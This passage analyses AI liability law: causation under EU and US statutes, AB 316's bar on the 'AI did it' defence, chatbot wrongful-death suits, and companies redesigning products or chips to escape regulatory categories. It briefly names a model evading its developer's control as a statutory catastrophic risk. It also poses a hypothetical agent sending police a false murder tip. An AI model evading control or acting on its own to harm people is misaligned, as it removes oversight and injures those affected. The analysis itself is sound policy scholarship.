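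The applicant whom the hiring tool ranked 212th gets none of this help, because the directive doesn't cover her kind of loss. Even if she can prove that the ranking was biased, she will have severe difficulty proving factual causation. Suppose a fair ranking would have given her a one in five chance of an interview, and one interviewee in ten got a job. Her chance of getting a job under a fair ranking would then have been only 2 percent.

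### "Caused or materially enabled"

Some laws that don't provide compensation also use causation in their definitions. These definitions determine which dangers a developer has to assess, prevent or report, mostly before any harm has occurred.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant certain disasters "caused or materially enabled" by the model:

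- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- the same scale of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

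The bill didn't define "materially enabled" or specify how many casualties count as "mass". "Enabled" covers more than "caused", since someone who lends a burglar a ladder enables the burglary without committing it.

New York's legislature revised its RAISE Act several times. The original bill and a later print of it both took over California's "caused or materially enabled", with a floor of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. What changed between them was the treatment of an *intervening actor*, a person whose own decision comes between the developer's conduct and the harm. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as first introduced, harm that such a person inflicted did not count against the developer unless its activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The New York State Senate's later print, the one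 that became law in 2025, replaced this with three conditions, all of which had to hold:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. A different design, or better security or safety measures, could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The second condition would be hard to meet. If one user in 50 million commits an atrocity, a developer can argue that the atrocity was a possible or even foreseeable consequence of releasing the model, but not a *probable* one. The counterargument is that with enough users, at least one such atrocity becomes probable. The text does not specify whether to assess probability per user or across all users.

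The 2026 amendments replaced the whole test with the concept of *catastrophic risk* from SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities "will materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a listed crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

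The amended wording on weapons presupposes a human attacker, so the attacker's decision no longer breaks the causal link between the model and the harm. Human involvement does, however, put a cyberattack outside the definition. If a hacker shuts down a power grid by following a model's instructions step by step, the attack is excluded no matter how much damage it does, although SB 1047 would have counted it.

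The current laws set the floor at 51 serious injuries in a single incident, which can have odd effects. A model that helped 40 separate attackers seriously injure ten people each would not reach the floor, despite 400 victims. SB 1047 expressly counted a series of cyberattacks together.

### Help that was also in the library

Suppose a man asks a frontier model how to make a poisonous gas. He releases the gas in a railway station and seriously injures 120 people, enough to meet every numerical threshold for harm. In one version, the model gives him instructions that are in a textbook at his local library. In the other, it also guides him for a week and identifies why his first attempts failed.

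| Law | Repeats the book | Coaches him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Excluded as public information | Probably a critical harm |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | No exclusion, but probably not a substantial factor | A critical harm if the attack was a "probable consequence" |
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | Excluded as public information | Within the definition if the help was expert-level |

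In the first version, probably none of the laws would hold the developer responsible, though for different reasons. New York's 2025 text had no exclusion for public information, but the library book would still have made it harder to call the model a substantial factor. The book also suggests that a refusal would not have prevented the attack, because the man could have gone to the library.

SB 1047 excluded information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get from other sources, whereas SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form", according to the California State Assembly's analysis. If a model combines instructions from 12 journal articles that anyone can order into a ready-made recipe, SB 1047's wording fits each piece, but under SB 53 the developer would struggle to show that the recipe is similar in form to the articles. If the sole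 source is a handbook that only a specialist could find and read, SB 53's exclusion might apply, but SB 1047's probably would not.

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ on whether another chatbot can count as an alternative source of the same information. SB 1047 disregarded only other covered models, so a developer could have pointed to a small, uncovered model that gave the same answer. SB 53 disregards every general-purpose model. That is the better rule, since otherwise each company could excuse its own model's answers by pointing to another company's model.

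An exclusion for public information is a cruder test than factual causation. In a lawsuit, causation depends on whether the particular user would really have found the information elsewhere, such as in a library book, and managed without the AI system's help. Under the statutes, the exclusion depends only on whether the information was publicly available. This suits a law that a company has to apply before release, when there is no particular user to assess.

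A developer can also measure how much its model adds. Suppose 4 of 100 novices succeed at a harmless stand-in task with a library, and 6 of 100 succeed with a library and the model. *R* is 1.5, and the chance that the model made the difference in any one success with the model is again one third. A victim who had to prove causation with that figure alone would lose, because the model must be more likely than not to have made the difference. But a contribution can be "material" without meeting that standard, so the same test result could oblige the developer to treat the danger as a catastrophic risk.

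### A reviewer, a supplier or a contract in between

Suppose a nurse in Munich reads "65 units" on the app's screen and gives the injection herself. The app's maker will say that she made the decision. That doesn't disprove factual causation, because an event can have two causes, and without the app she would have given 6.5 units. The maker has to argue instead that her failure to notice the error was so surprising that it broke the legal link between the app and the harm.

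It is hard to show that a human reviewer broke the causal link between an AI system and the harm when people are known to follow machines, as the experiments on recruiters showed. It is hardest when the company added the reviewer for appearances. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) discusses a warning from Wachter that firms could add a "token" human to an AI system to avoid liability. If the reviewer has eight seconds for each case, her mistakes are a predictable result of how the company or its customer set up the work. A reviewer with time, training and a record of overruling the tool is more likely to count as breaking the link, and rightly so, because her judgment decided the case.

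Under the EU directive, a company's liability to the injured person isn't reduced just because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm, so the nurse's mistake would not reduce what the app's maker owes. The patient's own fault can reduce that amount. If he had taken six or seven units for years and injected himself, the company could argue that he should have questioned a dose ten times as large.

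#### Several companies, none of them above half

When a system has several suppliers, a patient's claim can fail even if one of them was certainly at fault. Suppose experts estimate a 40 percent chance that the general-purpose model misread the comma, a 35 percent chance that the app's own code dropped it, and a 25 percent chance that a faulty image-processing program dropped it. A patient who has to prove which company was careless loses against all three, because none is more than 50 percent likely to have been at fault.

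Under the directive, he can avoid this by suing the app's maker over the finished product. The maker is liable for defective components that it built in, so he has to show that the app was defective, but not which part failed. The companies can argue about that among themselves afterwards. A component supplier is not liable if the defect came from the design of the product around it or from the product maker's instructions, which is what the model's developer would try to prove.

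#### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can sometimes use contracts to settle which of them pays for an injury, but the directive stops them from using a contract to avoid compensating the injured person. For example, a manufacturer that builds a small software firm's component into its product can agree not to seek to recover compensation from that firm. The patient still gets his money, and the manufacturer bears the loss.

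As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have voided any contract clause that shifted a developer's liability under the act to customers in exchange for access to its products. The bill passed without that provision. Both the 2025 text and the amended version preserve a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

### "The AI did it"

In California, defendants cannot argue that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", which prevents a company from using that defence to treat an agent that acted on its own as the intervening actor. The rule comes from AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. It has been in effect since 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts describes it as "narrow but targeted".

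The California Legislature's *California AB 316* (2025) is narrow because defendants can still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained.

If the agent in the earlier example had sent its false tip to police in Oakland, and they had arrested a man, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent contacting the police, and that the officers should have checked the tip. The man would still have to show that the developer had been careless, or find a theory of strict liability that fits.

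AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The two arguments are close, because much of what people mean by calling an agent autonomous is that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. A court could distinguish them by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A company that gives an agent email access and lets it choose its own methods can foresee that it might send somebody a damaging falsehood, even if nobody would have thought of a tip about a murder. If courts required the exact act to be foreseeable, AB 316 would change little except the wording of the defence.

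### Chatbots and deaths

Lawsuits over deaths raise the same issues, but the chatbot's user is the one who acts. US courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide, though they make exceptions. In *Garcia*, the case about the Florida teenager, the judge let the wrongful death claim proceed in May 2025 but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) calls the later settlement a landmark, but the settlement left causation undecided.

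*Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, expects causation to remain a case-by-case matter because many factors influence a suicide. It also argues that most such claims would fail, regardless of the evidence on causation, if constitutional free-speech protection covers what chatbots write. At that early stage of the case, the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold that it does.

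In a second case, a man killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit against OpenAI because related cases in state court would not resolve all the claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His reason was unrelated to whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

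Foreseeability is more directly in dispute in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow responds that the First Amendment does not shield the company from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

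If the case reaches a jury, she will also have to prove factual causation. The gunman's chat history can show what he asked and what ChatGPT answered, but not what he would have done that day with a search engine instead.

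## Redesigning systems to escape a category, and the rules against it

Long before anyone sues, the software company behind the hiring tool can read Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and change the product until it no longer seems to fit. If the company stops scoring applicants and sells a program that only files applications by job, it is complying honestly, because it has removed the feature that raised the legal concern. If it keeps selling the ranking tool but tells the authorities that the tool only files applications, that is *evasion*, because the company is breaking the law and hiding the breach.

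*Avoision*, conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, falls between the two. The company might delete the scores, leave the applicants in the same order and call the list a "suggested reading order". Recruiters would still start at the top and stop when they had enough people to interview.

Yew and colleagues take the word "avoision" from earlier legal scholarship and apply it only to strategies that are lawful, run against the law's intent and save the company money. Whether a strategy is lawful can stay unclear until a court rules on it, so a company that thinks it has found a loophole may turn out to have broken the law. The reading order would probably fail in the EU, since the Commission's draft guidelines treat ranking as a value judgment whatever the provider calls it.

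### Three ways out

Yew and colleagues sort avoision of the AI Act by how much of the law a company escapes. A company can leave the law's scope, fall under an exemption, or remain covered but move to a less strictly regulated category.

| Way out | Hypothesised for the AI Act | Observed elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the scope | Put a person or ordinary software between the AI and the user, and argue that the product is not an AI system | When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals instead |
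| Enter an exemption | Present commercial work as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
| Change category | Present a tool for schools as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use | Chrysler designed a car that counted as a light truck |

The middle column is mostly conjecture. Yew and colleagues, writing in 2025, found little documented avoision of the Act. Companies have had limited reason to redesign high-risk systems since then, because the main duties don't start until December 2027.

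Some of the conjectures are also weaker than others. Adding a human adviser probably doesn't take a product outside the Act's definition of an AI system, which expressly includes systems that produce recommendations. A better attempt would rely on geography. Suppose the hiring tool runs in Singapore, where a recruiter reads its ranking and emails ten names to an office in Munich. The Act applies to foreign companies if their system's output is used in the EU, and the company would argue that Munich received a person's shortlist rather than the system's output. It would probably still lose if it had set up the Singapore office to do Munich's hiring, because the Act's preamble seeks to prevent circumvention by extending the law to output intended for use in the EU. Google made a similar argument under an Illinois privacy law, saying its conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused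 to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs in question and uploaded them from Illinois.

The research exemption covers only systems developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. An employer that rejects real applicants during a "study" has another purpose, so the exemption doesn't apply. Yew and colleagues worry more that a company could build a dataset or model in its research lab, free of the Act's duties, and later use it in a product. That would help the company less than it seems, because the product has to comply when it goes on sale.

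Yew and colleagues suggest that the change of category in the schools example may already be happening, because companies describe their models as general and also offer them for education. This is thin evidence, since Annex III covers only certain uses in education, such as admissions and grading, and a general assistant that explains fractions was never high-risk. Distillation and selective testing are also ways to change category, since they can keep a model below a compute or capability threshold.

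Companies can also try to change which role the law assigns them. An employer that wants to stay a deployer might adapt a tool with written instructions instead of further training, and argue that it hasn't substantially modified the tool, even if the effect on applicants is the same. In data protection, Microsoft has similarly argued that schools were responsible for telling pupils about their data.

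### Chips built to fit a limit

The clearest documented case concerns hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The processing score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The department wanted to slow China's development of advanced AI, and training a large model takes thousands of linked chips.

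Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but slower links. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the newer H100.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to export | Restricted |
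| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free to export | Restricted |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Not yet designed | Free to export until April 2025 |

The slower links left chips sitting idle until data arrived from other chips, but engineers can work around that. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, using software written to get the most out of the slower links, according to its technical report.

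In October 2023 the department dropped link speed from the metric and restricted any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more, which covered the A800 and the H800. For chips that scored lower, it added a measure called *performance density*, the processing score divided by the chip's area, partly so that nobody could replace one large chip with several small ones.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under the next limit of 2,400. It was much weaker than the H100 at training models, but its full-speed links and faster memory made it good at running trained models. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government began granting licences later that year.

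Drafters should worry about the timing. Nvidia took about a month to offer a chip that fitted the 2022 limit, while the department took a year to change it.

### A car that counted as a truck

For the 2001 model year, US fuel-economy rules required a manufacturer's passenger cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7. A vehicle could count as a truck if removing its rear seats left a flat load floor. Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser, a small family car with removable seats, to meet that definition.

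The main benefit went to Chrysler's other trucks. Suppose a company sells 900,000 trucks that average 20.5 miles per gallon, which is too low. It adds 100,000 small cars that get 25 and count as trucks. The rules average fuel use per mile, so the new figure is

1,000,000 ÷ (900,000 ÷ 20.5 + 100,000 ÷ 25) ≈ 20.9

and the fleet passes, though nobody has improved a single truck. (The sales and mileage figures are invented.) Regulators eventually closed this route for cars with two rows of seats, starting with the 2012 model year. Chrysler had stopped making the PT Cruiser in 2010.

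Yew and colleagues add that Chrysler imported the cars with rear seats and then removed them to avoid a tax on trucks. This manoeuvre is much better documented for Ford, which shipped Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats installed, paid the 2.5 percent duty on passenger vehicles instead of the 25 percent duty on trucks, and removed the seats after the vans cleared customs. On a van worth $20,000, this saved $4,500. The US trade court accepted the arrangement in 2017, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2019, and Ford agreed in 2024 to pay $365 million.

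### Medical software that lists options

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software for doctors from the rules on medical devices. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must support a health professional's decision and let the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted this exemption narrowly in its 2022 guidance. A program could qualify if it offered a list of options, but not if it named one specific treatment. So the maker of a program that recommended only drug A had a reason to add drugs B and C below it, even though a doctor with four minutes per patient will often choose A either way.

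The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026 and now intends not to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Developers therefore have one less reason to pad a list with treatments nobody should choose. Regulators usually respond to redesigns meant to escape a category by widening the category, but narrowing it can be better if the old limit only made products worse.

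There is less evidence for this case than for the chips or the cars. Yew and colleagues cite an argument that a company can sometimes avoid device regulation by placing a medical professional at the output end of its software, but they don't name a product redesigned for that reason.

### When a redesign pays

Suppose meeting the high-risk duties would cost the software company €400,000. Redesigning the tool to escape them would cost €60,000, and the weaker product would lose €100,000 in sales. Escaping the duties would therefore cost €160,000 in total, €240,000 less than meeting them.

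The €400,000 figure is a real estimate, but its history is confused. Yew and colleagues give it as the upper end of possible compliance costs. It comes from a 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller applied the figure to a small business with a turnover of €10 million and one high-risk product, and estimated that it would equal about 40 percent of the firm's profits.

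Mueller took his numbers from a study that another think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), did for the Commission. CEPS objected to how he used them. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that the study put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. Mueller had probably added €330,000 and €71,400. A company pays the full amount only if it has no such system yet, and its next product costs less because the system is already in place.

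The two sides disagreed about whether to count the system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left it out of their own estimate because most companies that make AI already had one. That seems more plausible for a maker of medical devices than for a start-up selling hiring software. A later advocacy article, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, gives higher figures for a firm of 50 people making AI for regulated products, with initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 and up to €150,000 a year after that.

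These differences can reverse the company's decision. If it already has a quality management system and pays only the €71,400 for upkeep, complying is cheaper than losing €160,000 through the redesign. The decision also depends on the period. Over five years, with sales down by €100,000 each year, the redesign costs €560,000. Compliance costs between €550,000 and €687,000 across the CEPS range, so complying is slightly cheaper at the bottom of the range. All these estimates predate the final Act and its 2026 amendments, which let small firms without partner or linked companies simplify parts of the quality management system.

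#### Adding the risk of a fine

A redesign may also fail. Suppose the authorities decide that the tool is still high-risk and that the company meant to get around the rules. The company then has to comply after all and pay a fine, *F*. If *q* is the chance of this happening, the redesign pays as long as

€160,000 + *q* × (€400,000 + *F*) < €400,000

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The 2026 changes to the penalty rules extended the lower ceiling to *small mid-caps*, companies somewhat above the limit for a small firm (European Union, *Chapter XII*). The table assumes that misclassification is subject to this maximum and that the authorities impose it in full.

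| Company's turnover | Maximum fine | The redesign pays if the chance of failure is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €10 million (small firm) | €300,000 | 34% |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €3 million | 7% |
| €1 billion | €30 million | 0.8% |

Before the amendment, the company in the middle row faced a maximum fine of €15 million, and the redesign would have paid off only if the chance of failure was below 1.6 percent. Authorities rarely impose the maximum, so the real break-even chance is higher in every row. They may consider any money the company gained or saved by the breach, which should at least stop them from setting a fine so low that the company profits from it.

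### What happens to the risk

The savings don't depend on whether the new version is safer. A company can save exactly as much by hiding the scoring feature as by removing it.

Three redesigns of the hiring tool would affect its risk differently. The first removes the ranking and only files applications by job, which removes the danger of an unfair ranking. A tired recruiter may still read applications unfairly, but the AI Act would not have prevented that anyway. The second replaces the scores with folders labelled "strong", "possible" and "other", which leaves the risk about the same. The third keeps the order but hides the scores and the reasons for them. This is worse than the original because a recruiter can no longer see that a two-year gap for childcare moved an applicant down 90 places.

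An authority could test whether a redesign changed who gets interviewed by running the same 400 applications through the old and new versions. If recruiters using the new version interview 19 of the 20 people chosen with the old one, the company has changed little except the label. The test would cost little for any company that keeps its old software, but it compares only outcomes and doesn't show whether either version is fair.

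The documented cases are just as mixed. The H800 slowed large training runs a little without changing what each chip could compute. Reclassifying the PT Cruiser didn't change the car but allowed Chrysler's other trucks to use more fuel. Yew and colleagues describe how seeking an exemption could make an AI system less safe. A company could publish a model to get the open-source exemption but leave out the safety classifiers that came with its commercial version.

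### A parser, a scorer and a sorter

The hiring tool has three parts. A parser turns each CV into a table of qualifications, dates and employers, a scorer compares the table with the job description and produces a number, and a sorter puts the names in order. The parser seems to perform a narrow procedural task, which is one of the conditions for exemption under Article 6(3). The sorter hardly needs AI, since a spreadsheet can sort names. A company might therefore split the tool into three products and accept high-risk duties only for the scorer.

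The European Commission's draft rule on split systems blocks this by treating the three parts as one system. It treats a group of coordinating AI agents the same way, for example when one reads CVs, another compares the candidates and a third sends out the invitations.

A procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption only if it is "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The parser may be separable if it has its own contract, price and brand, but it still feeds the output if its table goes straight into the scorer.

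| Arrangement | Likely result under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| One company sells the three parts together | One high-risk system |
| The same company sells them under three contracts, set up to pass data along | One high-risk system |
| A payroll office uses the parser to fill in records of existing staff | The parser is outside |
| The company drops the scorer, and the sorter orders applicants by years of experience | Probably one high-risk system |
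| An independent firm sells a parser to everyone, and some employers connect a scorer | Unclear for the parser |

In the version without a scorer, no part evaluates anybody. But the parser determines whether a half-time year counts as a year and whether an internship counts at all, and the sorter turns the results into a ranking. Someone who looked at each part separately would miss how the parser affects the ranking.

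The independent parser is a harder case. Its maker may not know what customers connect it to, and the draft guidelines otherwise base classification on the provider's intended purpose. It would be harsh to hold the maker responsible for a scorer it has never seen. It would be better to hold the employer or software company that assembles the parts responsible, since it knows that the result ranks applicants, and the draft would be clearer if it said this.

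Several entries in Annex III of the Act cover systems that private parties use "on behalf of" a public authority, so a police force can't take a system off the list by hiring a contractor to run it. But an accounting firm that looks for money laundering to meet its own legal duties is acting for itself, so the entries on law enforcement don't cover it.

### Registration, reclassification and fines

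A company that relies on an Article 6(3) exemption has to register the system in an EU database before selling it. In 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this duty. The European Parliament and Council kept it, but their final text removes from each entry the short summary of why the provider thinks the system isn't high-risk and the list of member states where the provider sells it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this will make it hard to track systems from one country to another.

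The missing summary may matter more, because journalists can no longer read a provider's argument and compare it with the advertisements. An entry still shows which condition the provider relies on, so a journalist can see that the provider of a hiring product claims it performs "a narrow procedural task". The authorities can request the full assessment, but they would now have to find the suspicious entries without much help from outsiders.

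If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a provider has wrongly claimed the exemption, it must evaluate the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 80* page, a provider that made an honest mistake gets a deadline to make the system comply, and faces a fine only if it misses it. A provider that misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements faces a fine straight away. In both cases, the provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU.

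To fine a company immediately, an authority therefore has to prove why the company redesigned its system. An email saying "split the scorer off before the audit" would prove the motive, but careful companies don't write such emails. The redesign itself is evidence that is easier to obtain. If a company spent €60,000 on a change that made the product worse for its customers and no safer for applicants, it needs to give a reason for the expense other than escaping the category.

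The special procedure covers only providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption. If a provider instead says its product was never meant for hiring, an authority would have to use its general powers to pursue the company.

Enforcement may be easier against the largest companies. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. If a hiring tool runs on another firm's model, the national authorities normally remain in charge. The AI Office can inspect offices, question staff, and order a company to explain how a system works. It can also fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses.

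Yew and colleagues would go further and have independent assessors judge the risk, because so much avoision depends on companies classifying themselves. This would help identify a disguised ranking tool. But the assessors would also need to see products that providers claim are outside the category, and checking all of these would cost far more than checking only the products that providers admit are high-risk.

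### Reviews and combined triggers

A legislator can also plan to correct the category later. The AI Act requires a yearly review of Annex III, plus a wider review by August 2028 and every four years after that, according to the European Commission's *Article 112* page.

The first yearly review shows the weakness of a fixed timetable. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says that many member states saw no need to change Annex III and generally thought it too early, since the high-risk rules didn't yet apply. That was reasonable, but it means nobody has tested whether the reviews can detect avoision. They would also be slow to correct it, because after the Commission adopts a change to Annex III, Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can give themselves three more.

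Combining two triggers makes a law harder to escape if meeting either one is enough for coverage, and easier if both are required. Suppose 100 systems meet two conditions, and providers could redesign 30 of them to fail the first and 20 to fail the second, with the two abilities independent. If the law covers systems that meet either condition, a system must fail both to escape, and providers could redesign only 6 to do so (30 percent of 20). If the law requires both conditions, failing one is enough, and 44 could escape. The 2022 chip rule required both, so slower links were enough to take the A800 out of it. The drawback of an either/or trigger is that it covers more harmless systems.

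On 16 October 2026, China proposed draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft could restrict exports of models with either at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). A developer could easily avoid the parameter threshold by cutting a model from 2.1 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion and training it on about 11 percent more text, which would take the same amount of computing. The capability condition could still cover that model, provided someone can measure what counts as world-leading.

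The draft's definition of an export leaves a much larger gap. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the definition covers deploying restricted models overseas but excludes access through websites, apps, programming interfaces and online software services. Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use a restricted model. The developer would need a licence to install the model on the bank's computers, but could use simplified licensing if it ran the model in its own data centre in Indonesia. If it ran the model in Shanghai and the bank connected over the internet, the controls wouldn't apply.

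Whether that is a loophole depends on what the controls are for. If China mainly wants to keep the model's files and design out of foreign hands, serving customers from Shanghai achieves that, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba can keep their foreign business. But the commerce ministry also said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own. A criminal abroad can get help with malicious software through a website just as well as from a copy of the model, so preventing that would depend on the developer's own safeguards.

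### A general rule against avoision

Specific fixes come after somebody has found the gap. Tax law has long faced this problem, and many countries now have a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which lets the authorities ignore an arrangement that follows the letter of tax law but defeats its aim. Under a 2016 EU directive, tax authorities must ignore arrangements that are not genuine if obtaining a tax advantage was a main purpose and the advantage defeats the object of the law. An arrangement isn't genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons reflecting economic reality. The UK's 2013 rule is narrower and applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

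A similar clause in an AI law might let a regulator ignore a change to a product if a main purpose of the change was to leave a category, the change defeats the category's aim, and it has no other real use. A company that stopped ranking applicants would escape the high-risk duties, even if avoiding them was its only purpose, because the category aims to protect people from unfair rankings and the company no longer ranks anyone. The company that renamed its scores "strong", "possible" and "other" would still have a high-risk system.

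The tax rule doesn't fit AI perfectly. A tax office that disregards an arrangement can still collect what the company owed, with interest, but if an AI regulator disregards a redesign two years later, it is too late to test the tool before it rejects anyone. The clause would work mainly by deterring companies with the threat of a fine and by imposing duties from the date of the regulator's decision.

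The main objection to these rules is that they undermine *legal certainty*, the principle that people should be able to find out in advance what the law requires of them. Nvidia could fairly say that the US government had published a numerical limit and that the A800 complied with it. If officials can ignore a limit when they dislike the result, companies can't rely on it, and officials have room to pursue companies they dislike for other reasons. The rules would also burden small companies more. A large company can pay lawyers for an opinion on whether its redesign is "genuine", while a start-up might drop a harmless change, or even one that made its product safer.

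Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same seats in Ford's vans, so this worry is practical as well as theoretical. Yew and colleagues concede that loopholes may be inherent in written law and that some lead to useful innovation.

The objection is stronger against punishing a company than against reclassifying its tool. A company told that its tool will count as high-risk from next spring loses the savings it hoped for, but a fine for last year penalises it for misreading an unclear rule. Article 80 already makes this distinction by reserving the immediate fine for deliberate circumvention. A general clause could do the same and put the burden of proof on the regulator. It could also let companies ask for a ruling in advance, as South Korea's science ministry does for high-impact systems. A company that had made its tool safer would have every reason to ask, while one that had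 only hidden the scores would have to explain the change to the regulator before selling the tool.
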